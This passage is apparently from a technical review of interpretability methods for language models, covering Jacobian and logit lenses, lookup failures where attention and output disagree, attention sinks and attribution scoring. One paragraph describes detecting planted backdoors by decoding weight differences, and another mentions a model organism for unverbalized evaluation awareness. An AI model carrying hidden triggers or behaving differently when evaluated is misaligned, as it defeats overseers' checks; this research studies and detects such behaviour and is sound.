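Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" also appeared in the readouts of ambiguous English text, such as crossword clues or a sentence with an unexpected line break. In a preliminary result, steering against these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. The lens could show these ideas only because Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases.

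The spider example also works on Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, according to *J-Space*. The logit lens produced words such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers and showed "spider" only after layer 26.

A test on GPT-2 had the opposite result. For 60 prompts, the experimenter recorded how highly each lens ranked the token that the model finally predicted. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in the medium model (355 million). The Jacobian lens was reported to do better at the remaining layer, but the difference was negligible, with median ranks of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens. In the small model, the Jacobian lens ranked the predicted token thousands of places down in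 early layers, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and about 43rd at every layer tested.

Much of this result was predictable. The test measures next-token recovery, on which the Jacobian lens also came last in Claude, and includes no unspoken intermediate steps. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The amount of fitting text is a less convincing explanation, because increasing it from 30 sequences to 150 changed little, and Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 on Claude for the Jacobian lens to beat both other lenses at finding intermediate steps. Model size may matter, but the Jacobian lens did find intermediate steps in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is only about twice the size of GPT-2 medium.

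The Jacobian lens's worse performance on future tokens is harder to dismiss, since it takes future tokens into account and the logit lens does not. The experimenter scored the words that came one to five tokens later. At the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave these words log-probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, making them thousands of times less probable. In the medium model, the gap grew from 5.0 nats one token ahead to 7.3 nats five tokens ahead. This measure heavily penalises a readout that is confident about the wrong words, even if the right ones rank fairly high. It also rewards a readout that favours common words, which make up most of any text. The result still shows that the Jacobian lens isn't an improvement on every model, and anyone using it on a new model should first check it on concepts that model is known to compute.

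### Common words and oversized coordinates

The GPT-2 test also uncovered two ways in which a lens can score well or badly for reasons unrelated to the text. The first comes from the model's final normalisation, which adds a fixed vector β after rescaling the state. If w(v) is the row of W for token v, and n is the rescaled state, then

logit(v) = w(v) · n + w(v) · β

The second term doesn't depend on the prompt. In GPT-2 it correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of each token's frequency, so common tokens start with an advantage under any lens that uses the model's own output formula. If the toy model gave "the" an advantage of 1, the logit for "the" in the middle state would rise from 1.5 to 2.5, which is higher than the logit for "France".

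At the first layer of GPT-2 small, removing this term worsened the right token's median rank from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the Jacobian lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median rank of about 25,000, so the Jacobian lens ranked the right tokens lower than chance would. The logit lens still did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers. Token frequency therefore inflated both lenses' scores but did not explain the gap between them.

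The second artefact comes from outlier dimensions, coordinates in which hidden states have far larger values than elsewhere. For example, one coordinate might be close to 100 in every text while the others lie between −2 and 2. Even with a weight of only 0.1 in the lens, the large coordinate adds about 10 to the result each time, so the readout looks much the same whatever the text.

When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian lens's matrix, the reduced lens had a better median rank than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them generic filler. The remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's three known outlier dimensions. Commas and similar tokens are often the right prediction, so a lens that returned them every time could get a good median rank.

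In *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer reports a related problem in GPT-2 medium. A few directions in the averaged Jacobian had about ten times the gain of the path that carries the state through unchanged, and they gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the Jacobian improved next-token agreement at every layer. Some improvement was inevitable, because a large enough multiple turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens once normalisation cancels the overall scale. Only the corrected lens's small lead over the logit lens at layer 12, 0.294 to 0.275, suggests that the Jacobian contributed something useful.

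Large models also have oversized coordinates. *An Exploration of the J-Lens*, an unfinished analysis, reports that Gemma-4-31B's final normalisation shrinks some directions about 30 times more than others. When influence was measured by how far a change moved the final hidden state, a handful of directions seemed to account for nearly all of it. Most of that influence disappeared after correcting for the shrinking, and steering along those directions hardly affected the output. A token readout avoids this error because it includes the normalisation, but a study of the Jacobian matrix alone may not.

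### Newer lenses

*R-Lens* attributes much of the noise in the Jacobian lens's early readouts to the lens itself, not to a lack of concepts in the early layers. Errors can build up as the Jacobian is computed backwards from the last layer. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating some nonlinear quantities, such as the number by which normalisation divides the state, as constants during that calculation.

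In a prompt about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the token "sushi" by layer 2 with the R-lens, but not until layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the Jacobian lens. The R-lens's improvement over the Jacobian lens was greatest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the largest model tested, and absent in the smallest models.

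An association as early as layer 2 could come partly from the lens, if the vectors for "sushi" and "Japan" are similar before the model processes the input. An ablation test on 30 two-hop questions makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian or logit lens's direction. But if the direction for "Japan" overlaps with "sushi", removing it would also damage the model's representation of the question, so the test doesn't fully separate the lens's effect from the model's own computation.

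Another refinement, the J++-lens, uses the same correction and adds some training. It sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and weights the clusters so that the readout shows known intermediate steps. The risk is the opposite of the tuned lens's, because a lens trained to show intermediate steps will do well on similar tests.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran a more independent test in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on, by decoding the differences between a model's weights before and after a backdoor was planted. The J++-lens ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, and it beat the logit lens in all 12. The ordinary Jacobian lens often improved the word's rank within single layers but rarely its combined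 rank across layers, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. When Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded differences between hidden states instead of weights, neither lens was consistently better than the logit lens.

Even with a fixed lens, the result depends on which words the experimenter counts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used Jacobian lens readouts to predict whether a model would later write a particular marker. The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen case with the marker ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. With a list of words taken from Anthropic's work, the median over four sets of prompts was 0.531. An extended word list gave 0.717 on the same prompts.

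## Attention on the right value, output of the wrong one

Suppose a prompt contains "KEY1 = apple" and "KEY2 = banana", followed by a long stretch of other text and a question asking for the value of KEY1. The answer is a token in the prompt, so we can compare attention and output directly. They disagree if the model attends to "apple" but outputs "banana". Small language models often fail at such lookups, and when they fail, their hidden states often still contain the right value. There is less evidence that they also attend to the right value when they fail. The clearest cases of models attending to the right value but giving the wrong answer come from models that answer questions about images.

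### A lookup task with competing values

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) defines a procedural hallucination as a wrong answer to a question whose answer is fully determined by the prompt. The main task is the two-key lookup above. A harder version assigns three values in turn to the same key and asks for the first. Every value is one of about 50 short, single-token words, so a random guess among them would be right about 2% of the time.

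They sort errors with two differences between logits:

GateGap = highest logit of any of the 50 candidates − highest logit of any other token

ValueGap = logit of the right value − highest logit of a wrong candidate

If GateGap is negative, the model makes a gating error (stage 2A) and outputs something that isn't a candidate, such as a punctuation mark. If GateGap is positive but ValueGap is negative, the model makes a binding error (stage 2B) and outputs a wrong candidate. For example, if the right value is "apple" and the logits are 5 for "banana", 4 for "apple" and 3 for a comma, GateGap is 2 and ValueGap is −1, so the model makes a binding error. Both errors belong to stage 2 because the scheme assumes that the model has already computed the right value internally in stage 1.

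The type of error depends heavily on the filler text. In most of the tests, the filler repeated the wrong value 12 times. The table compares this with filler that repeats one meaningless token. Each row uses 800 two-key prompts on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B.

| Filler | Distance in tokens | Correct answers | Errors that name a wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the wrong value 12 times | 128 | 99.9% | 100% |
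| Contains the wrong value 12 times | 256 | 10.7% | 65.0% |
| Contains the wrong value 12 times | 512 | 0.3% | 97.7% |
| One token repeated | 128 | 3.0% | 43.0% |
| One token repeated | 256 | 2.6% | 20.8% |
| One token repeated | 512 | 0% | 1.3% |

Binding errors therefore dominate mainly when the filler repeats the wrong value. Karim and colleagues often attribute these errors to recency bias, a preference for the latest value, but the repetition also makes the wrong value more frequent. Recency bias is also not universal. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models it tested, earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than later values disrupted recall of earlier ones.

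### The right value in the final layer

Karim and colleagues then trained a linear probe on half of the trials to predict the right value from the hidden state at the last position, and tested it on the binding errors in the other half. In the two-key task at a distance of 256 tokens, the probe on the final layer recovered the right value in 73.9% of these errors, compared with 8.3% for the middle layer and 1.9% (chance level) for the starting vectors. The final-layer figure fell to 39.0% at 512 tokens. In the three-value task, it was 35.4% at 256 tokens and 12.4% at 512.

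The study expresses the gap in terms of information. If V is the right value, H the hidden state and Y the model's choice among the candidates, then the mutual information I(V; H) is what the state holds about the right value, and I(V; Y) is what the output makes use of. For M equally likely candidates and an error rate ε, Fano's inequality gives

I(V; Y) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε · ln(M − 1)

where h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. The model's best candidate was wrong in 74.5% of trials, which gives at least 0.45 nats. Putting the probe's error rate of 26.1% into the same formula gives 2.32 nats. Karim and colleagues treat the second number as a rough guide, because it covers only the trials with binding errors. The first has a weakness too. It is a lower bound, so it can't show that the output used little information.

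The right value may have been the model's second choice, since the model's own output is also an almost linear readout of the final state. In a separate run of the same setting, ValueGap averaged −1.81, which makes the right value about a sixth as probable as the leading wrong candidate. A probe trained on right answers can learn to prefer the runner-up. It could also learn a shortcut. The template always asks for KEY1 and the filler always repeats the other value, so the probe can pick the value that came first or appeared once, without detecting which value the model has linked to KEY1.

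Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, ran a control for the shortcut. Their prompts paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens and asked for the word paired with one of the nouns. On the trials that models got wrong, a probe found the right word about 32% of the time, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5% for a random pick from the eight. For the control, they kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that used only position or frequency would return the same word every time. Their probe's answer changed with the question and was right about 50% of the time. This makes it likely that the states hold the pairing itself, although the control included questions the models answered correctly.

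### Attempts to repair the answer

In one intervention, Karim and colleagues repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 in the two-key task, and from 0% to 76.3% in the three-value task. The repetition failed for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in the three-value task at 2,048 tokens, where accuracy reached only 0.3% because the model had stopped outputting candidates.

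Repeating the right value close to the question can correct the answer, but this doesn't show that the model made better use of the value already in its final state. The study defines two controls, repeating an irrelevant assignment and repeating the wrong value, but reports no results for them.

Ravulapalli and colleagues tried to repair errors by changing the model's hidden state. For each possible answer, they averaged the hidden states at one layer. Whenever the probe disagreed with the model's output, they added a vector pointing from the output's average to the average for the probe's choice, without using the right answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Adding a random vector of the same size repaired only 2 to 18% of the errors.

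This is better evidence that the decoded value can drive the output, but the effect varied widely. Steering towards the true answer repaired every error in some models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so the state at the chosen layer has limited control over that model's output. The probe-guided repair also turned between 3% and 36% of originally correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model.

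### Where attention went in failed lookups

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* reports no attention weights for these trials. The model must have attended to the right value, at least indirectly, because the probe found that value at the last position and only attention moves information between positions. It is unknown how this attention compared with the attention on the wrong value.

The closest evidence comes from an activation-patching experiment by Karim and colleagues. They built pairs of prompts with the same keys and values. One prompt in each pair contained random filler, and the model answered it correctly. The other repeated the wrong value, and the model answered it incorrectly. They copied the output of one attention module or MLP at a time from the successful run into the failing one, and measured how much of the lost margin between the right value and its competitor each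 copied output restored. Late attention modules restored the most, up to 18% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 36% in Gemma-2-2B-it. Copying the last MLP's output made the margin worse by about a fifth in Qwen and Gemma, but helped slightly in Llama.

Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention restores the right value and late MLPs corrupt it. The attention result suggests a less favourable view of attention, since its output must already have been worse in the failing runs than in the successful ones. The conclusion about MLPs doesn't follow, because if the last MLP's output had caused the error, replacing it with the output from a successful run should have helped.

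*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured the attention weights and found that attention to the right value drops when lookups fail. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of other text and asked for the code. For each of five small models, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to this sentence in a short prompt. These heads gave the sentence 0.51 to 0.77 of their attention in the short prompt, but 0.17 to 0.31 when the surrounding text consisted of similar sentences. The logarithm of this attention share explained 35 to 58% of the variance in how much probability the right code lost, while the logarithm of the text's length explained 2 to 8%.

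Because attention weights come from a softmax, similar sentences draw more attention away from the right one than extra length does. If the right sentence scores 10 and a thousand irrelevant tokens each score 0, the right sentence gets e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 1,000), or about 96% of the attention. Adding one similar sentence that also scores 10 cuts this to about 49%.

Most of the decline in performance in Liu's experiment came from sentences that gave the river a different code. Accuracy was at least 97% without such a sentence and between 25 and 52% with at least one. But a prompt with two codes for the river has no single right answer, so some loss was appropriate. A model that split its probability equally between two codes would lose ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 nats with one conflicting code, so ambiguity explains about half of its loss. Liu also did not intervene on attention, so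 the drop in attention may accompany the error without causing it.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a similar association in arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant details, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave those details more attention when its answer was wrong. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) provides causal evidence. It identified about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, that carry the influence of distracting text. Preventing these heads from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. These heads had little overlap with the ones that retrieve the right evidence. One group of heads may therefore attend to the right value while another brings in the wrong one, and a single attention figure for the whole model would hide this.

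### Right region of the image, wrong answer

Vision-language models usually convert an image into tokens, each covering a small patch, and process them together with the text. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In the deeper layers of several model families, patches in the marked region received more attention than the others, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

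To test whether models could make better use of this, they averaged the attention from the layers that best located the marked regions, darkened the parts of the image that received little of it, and ran the model on the altered image. Exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models and four sets of questions. But for four of the models, including the one with the largest gain, the attention map came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, because of memory problems, so those gains don't show that the models had attended to the right region themselves. The two Qwen and two Gemma models gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, and most of their errors remained. Gemma3-4B, for example, went from 56.6% to 61.2%.

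Models may attend to the right part of the input in only a minority of their failures. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 errors by LLaVA-1.5 on questions about whether an object was in a picture. In about 15% of them, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object, but the model answered that it was absent. Conversely, attention was scattered in about 22% of the correct cases, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. *MMLongCite* (2025), which tests long inputs of text and images, found that high attention on the evidence was necessary but not sufficient for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer correctly.

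A model's prior knowledge can outweigh what an image shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B attending to the right details of pictures such as a three-legged animal and still giving the wrong count. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, traced this conflict in 11 models, using images such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They measured what attention heads contribute to the answer rather than where they attend. In each model, they picked the 20 heads that most strongly promoted the answer shown in the image. Disabling these heads reversed 4 to 25% of the image-based answers in seven of the eight architectures, while disabling random heads reversed at most 6.5%.

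Across nine models, amplifying the heads threefold corrected only 12 to 33% of the answers that had followed expectation instead of the image. On a second set of images, amplifying the chosen heads worked better than amplifying random ones in only five of the nine models. Evidence from the image reaches the answer through these heads, but strengthening it usually isn't enough to correct the answer.

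### Why a large weight can have little effect

Since each attention weight multiplies a value vector, Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, calculates the contribution of the token at position s to the logit of an output word y, through one head, as

contribution = A(t, s) · [ w(y) · O v(s) ]

where A(t, s) is the attention weight, v(s) the value vector, O the matrix that produces the head's output, and w(y) the word's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose a head gives "apple" a weight of 0.7 and "banana" 0.3, and the terms in square brackets are 1 for "apple" promoting itself and 4 for "banana" promoting itself. The head then adds 0.7 to the logit of "apple" and 1.2 to that of "banana". It favours the wrong answer while attending mostly to the right one.

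*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that attention sinks arise because the weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its attention somewhere. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured the first token's value vectors in five models and found them typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that the length of a head's combined value vector can't exceed the weighted sum of the individual lengths. If 0.9 of the attention goes to a vector of length 0.1 and the rest to vectors of length 1, the result has a length of at most 0.19, so the head barely changes the hidden state.

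Some attention sinks can be harmful. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Sinks also occur in models that process images, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, so a bright spot on an attention map may not mark evidence.

Unlike an attention weight, a contribution can also be negative. Zeng gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of contradictory instructions, one from the system prompt and one from the user. In 25.6% of these conflicts, one instruction raised the logit of the first output token and the other lowered it. The attention weights alone would show only that the model had attended to both.

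Finally, attention heads have different functions. *DySCO* (2026) reports that retrieval heads, which copy tokens from earlier in the text, make up less than 5% of all heads. Researchers find them by hiding a sentence in irrelevant text and counting how often each head attends to the token the model is copying (*From Interpretability to Performance*, 2026). An average over all heads therefore mostly reflects heads that aren't doing the lookup. Some heads also have opposite effects on the output. In the three-value task, Karim and colleagues found that removing one head in Gemma-2-2B-it raised the right value's margin by 0.51 logits, while removing another lowered it by 0.32.

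### From the dispute of 2019 to learned weights

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that one could often change the weights without changing the output much. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model's own weights aren't meaningless just because other weights would also work. Both papers mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, whereas explaining a transformer's output this way also requires combining the weights of hundreds of heads.

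The rule for combining attention weights across layers makes a large difference. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules on 350 reading-comprehension questions with Llama 3.1-8B. Attention rollout, an older method, multiplies the full attention matrices of successive layers. The new method takes the strongest weight that any head in a layer gives to a prompt token, and multiplies these maxima across layers. On a scale where 1 means ranking the answer's tokens above all others, a random ranking scored 0.113, rollout 0.147 and the new method 0.601. This test rewards finding the right answer in the text, even if the model did not use it. But the new method also did much better than rollout in a test that removed the highest-ranked tokens and measured the effect on the output.

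Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let data decide how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient θ and scores a piece of the prompt, s, as

score(s) = Σ over heads of θ(head) · attention(head, s)

They found the coefficients θ by removing random halves of the prompt, recording how the probability of the model's original response changed, and adjusting θ until the summed scores of the remaining pieces best predicted these changes.

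For example, suppose one head gives the right passage a weight of 0.6 and an irrelevant one 0.1, while a second head gives them 0 and 0.7. A plain average ranks the irrelevant passage first, at 0.4 to 0.3. If removals support a coefficient of 1 for the first head and only 0.1 for the second, the weighted sum ranks the right passage first, at 0.6 to 0.17.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, in tasks that included summarising news and answering questions from documents. One test removed the five highest-scoring pieces and measured how far the response's probability fell. The other checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as methods that fit new scores to every example, which takes at least 32 runs of the model each time.

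Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs. Scoring a new response then took less than half the time of a single run, so the compute saved offsets the compute used in training after roughly 2,000 responses. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. On questions that required two passages out of several, deleting low-scoring passages also improved the models' answers.

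AT2 estimates which tokens led the model to its response. If a lookup fails and the model answers "banana" instead of "apple", AT2 would identify the text that led to "banana" but not show how close the model was to answering "apple". Adding up scores also misses redundancy. If a prompt states the value of KEY1 twice, removing either copy may change nothing while removing both changes the answer, and no pair of scores can represent that by addition.

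## Attribution: whether the right prompt words drive a prediction

In "A report about the Impressionists has", the verb is singular because of "report", although the plural "Impressionists" comes right before it. Given the first five words, GPT-2 Small assigns "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. The correct form gets the higher probability, but this could be for a reason unrelated to "report", such as "has" appearing more often in the training text. Attribution methods estimate which words of the prompt produced the difference. Attention weights do not reliably identify those words.

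In 2023, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* used this sentence to introduce a method called ALTI-Logit. The method explains the difference between the logits of "has" and "have", so anything that raises both equally cancels out. The difference here is 3.1, which makes "has" about 22 times as probable as "have".

### Dividing a logit among components and words

The final hidden state is a sum of additions, so every logit is a sum too. Direct logit attribution multiplies each addition by the candidate word's row in the unembedding matrix:

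logit(y) = w(y) · h(0) + Σ over components c of w(y) · u(c)

Here u(c) is what component c, an attention head or an MLP, adds at the last position. To explain the difference between two words' logits, one uses w(has) − w(have) in place of w(y). In the toy model, the final logit for Paris is 3 higher than the logit for France. The middle state contributes −1 to that difference and the later layer contributes 4. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives the same formula, which ignores the final normalisation.

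The terms often cancel. Across 18 models, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the opposing contributions were typically seven times as large as the net result. At that ratio, a lead of 3.1 logits for "has" would be the difference between 24.8 logits favoring "has" and 21.7 favoring "have". The number of components that matter therefore depends on how they are counted. In one model, tens of components were enough to reach 90% of the signed total, but reaching 90% of the total with signs ignored took tens of thousands.

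ALTI-Logit extends attribution from model components to prompt words. At each layer, it calculates how much each prompt position contributes to the logit difference through the attention module. In later layers, the state at a position is a mixture of several words, so the method estimates each word's share and divides the position's contribution accordingly. In the paper's example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the word "time". If "upon" makes up half of the first position's state and a quarter of the second's, it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

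For the Impressionists sentence, ALTI-Logit attributes the singular verb prediction to "report". The scores exclude the MLPs' direct contributions, which the paper examines separately. It reports, for instance, that a single MLP dimension in GPT-2 Small's last layer promotes singular verbs over plural ones.

### Gradients and removals

Other methods look only at how the output responds to the input. Let D be logit(has) − logit(have), and let x(s) be the starting vector of prompt token s. A common gradient method multiplies this vector by the rate at which D changes with it:

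gradient score(s) = ∂D/∂x(s) · x(s)

A removal method runs the model again without the token:

removal score(s) = D(prompt) − D(prompt without s)

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while removal measures the effect of a large one, so the two can disagree. Suppose "report" raises D in proportion to its strength until it has added 3, at half its actual strength, and adds nothing beyond that. A tiny change around the actual strength has no effect, so the gradient score is 0, while the removal score is 3. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that both approaches are inherently limited, because gradients don't predict the effect of changes as large as those people make, and removals give the model inputs unlike its training text.

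Removal, the gradient method above and a method that uses only the gradient's size all failed to pick out "report" in the Impressionists sentence, and they disagreed with one another. In tests of grammar and name prediction on several small models, ALTI-Logit generally ranked the words that determine the right answer higher than these methods did. These tests only partly measure attribution, because an accurate method will score badly if the model gets the verb right from "A" instead of "report". However, ALTI-Logit also gave the decisive words smaller contributions when GPT-2 XL preferred the wrong form, which suggests that the model relies on them.

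### Explaining a word, a distribution or a level of confidence

Often there is no single pair of words to compare. A translator, for example, can begin a sentence in many acceptable ways. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, propose a gradient score that can explain different features of the output. It uses a matrix of derivatives, as the Jacobian lens does to decode hidden states, but links each prompt token to the final state on one particular prompt:

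influence(s) = ‖ vᵀ · ∂n/∂x(s) ‖

Here n is the normalised final state and v is a direction the experimenter chooses. The score measures how far a tiny change of fixed size to token s can move n along v. One backward pass through the model gives the score for every token.

If v is a word's row in the unembedding matrix, the score explains that word's logit (Semantic Scope). If v is the direction in which a small change in n alters the output probabilities most, the score explains the whole output distribution (Fisher Scope). If v points along n itself, the score explains the model's confidence (Temperature Scope), because lengthening n multiplies every logit by the same factor. Doubling the toy model's final state would raise the probability of Paris from 0.79 to 0.95 without changing the ranking of the words.

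In one example, Semantic Scope traced Llama 3.2's prediction of "liberal" to "Columbia" and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". When the model translated Dante, Fisher Scope traced "world" to "mondo", but attributed the prediction to several Italian words where no word-for-word translation was possible. None of the scores has a sign, so a high score for "Impressionists" could mean that the word makes "has" more likely or that it makes "have" more likely.

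### Right answers and the words they should rest on

Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, consider attribution scores too unstable for checking a benchmark result and instead measure where in a text the model assigns low probability to the words. One of their prompts presents "Andrei approached the person with a green chair" as ambiguous and "Andrei approached the person who had a green chair" as unambiguous. Another version swaps the sentences, which makes the labels wrong. A model passes if its perplexity is lower on the correct version. They then calculate how much of the difference in perplexity occurs at the pivotal words, the few words that distinguish the two sentences.

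The tests used the base versions of Gemma3-4B, Mistral0.3-7B, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. In a control task made of nonsense words and one real word, most of the difference occurred at the real word, as it should. On the main tasks, accuracy was not correlated with the share of the difference at the pivotal words. By a second measure, which subtracts what a typical token contributes, the pivotal words explained at most 50% of the difference in two grammar tasks and in a task about stereotypes, where full stops also contributed. In the ambiguity task, they sometimes explained all of it.

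Prins and colleagues conclude that the models use cues other than the expected ones. That is possible, but the perplexity results don't establish it. The two versions of a prompt differ only in the position of the pivotal words, so those words must be the source of every difference in perplexity, including the differences at later full stops. The method shows where perplexity is high, but not why. A removal or replacement test would come closer to identifying the cause.

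### Removing the top-ranked words

Researchers usually test an attribution method, as they did AT2, by removing the tokens it ranks highest and measuring how far the predicted word's probability falls. Liu and colleagues replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the changes in the correct word's log-probability into one score. The table gives results for LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on distant context. Integrated gradients, one of the older methods, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. This averaging would solve the ceiling problem in the example above.

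| Method | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.43 |
| Gradient × input | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.70 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.78 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −1.55 | −1.78 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.81 |

More negative scores are better. Fisher Scope matched or beat the older methods on all six models tested, both here and on German-to-English translation, though usually by a small margin. This surprised Liu and colleagues, because Fisher Scope doesn't use any information about which word is right. They infer that influence on the whole distribution is a better sign of what causes a prediction than influence on one logit. But the test may favour scores based on the whole distribution, because zeroing a token that every prediction depends on also lowers the right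 word's probability, even if the token is unrelated to that word.

Removing the words that matter most can make the target more likely if the target is a line break or punctuation mark, because models default to these when removal destroys the context. A correct ranking of the words would then score worse on the test. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) therefore restricted its test to confident predictions of ordinary words, since two thirds of the targets would otherwise have been line breaks and punctuation marks.

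Softer tests try to keep the input closer to natural text by blanking out each token at random, with a probability that depends on its score, instead of deleting the top tokens outright. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that such tests favour methods with high average scores. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the words identically, but when the scores serve as probabilities of keeping a word, the first method keeps three words on average and the second only one, so the first preserves the prediction better.

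Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the expected number of words equal across methods. With this correction, their own method did well on Llama and Mistral models when the test removed important words, but no method was best overall when the test kept only those words. The words whose removal most changes a prediction are not necessarily enough to produce it by themselves.

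Another option is to average over everything that could have stood in a word's place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of a prompt token as

A(s) = ln [ P(response | prompt) / Σ P(s′ | rest of prompt) · P(response | prompt with s′) ]

where the sum runs over every token s′ in the vocabulary. This avoids gaps in the text, but it answers a narrower question. After "A", almost any noun that could replace "report" is singular. Suppose replacements with a total probability of 0.9 leave "has" at 2.2% and the rest lower it to 0.1%. The average is then 1.99%, and the score for "report" is only 0.10. The noun may control the verb, yet the score is low because the rest of the prompt already implies a singular noun. Shilpika and colleagues tried the score on eight models but only seven prompts, too few to show how it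 compares with other methods in general.

### When the model fills the gap

Models can also recover the correct prediction after part of the prompt is removed. For example, if "2, 4, 6, 8" loses its second number, the next number is still 10. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied such recoveries in small attention-only transformers trained on undamaged number sequences and in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They damaged part of the prompt, then patched in hidden states from an undamaged run. In the larger of the attention-only models, patching a damaged position in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the undamaged positions had the greater effect, and in the layers near the end, almost all of the effect came from patching the last position.

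A small removal score is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored a word in the original prompt. Training can also make a model better at recovering from damaged input. Garg and Beck trained a model further on moderately damaged sequences, after which it could still get half its answers right with 90% of positions damaged, up from 40% before. Its accuracy on intact sequences did not measurably fall. In a model trained this way, removal scores would make many words look unimportant.

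Attribution methods can also credit irrelevant text, especially in long prompts. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in unrelated text and asked for the password. Only the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question should receive credit for "Yin". With Llama-2-7B, several attribution methods, including AT2, gave more than half of their total score to irrelevant text even in short prompts, and more than 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens.

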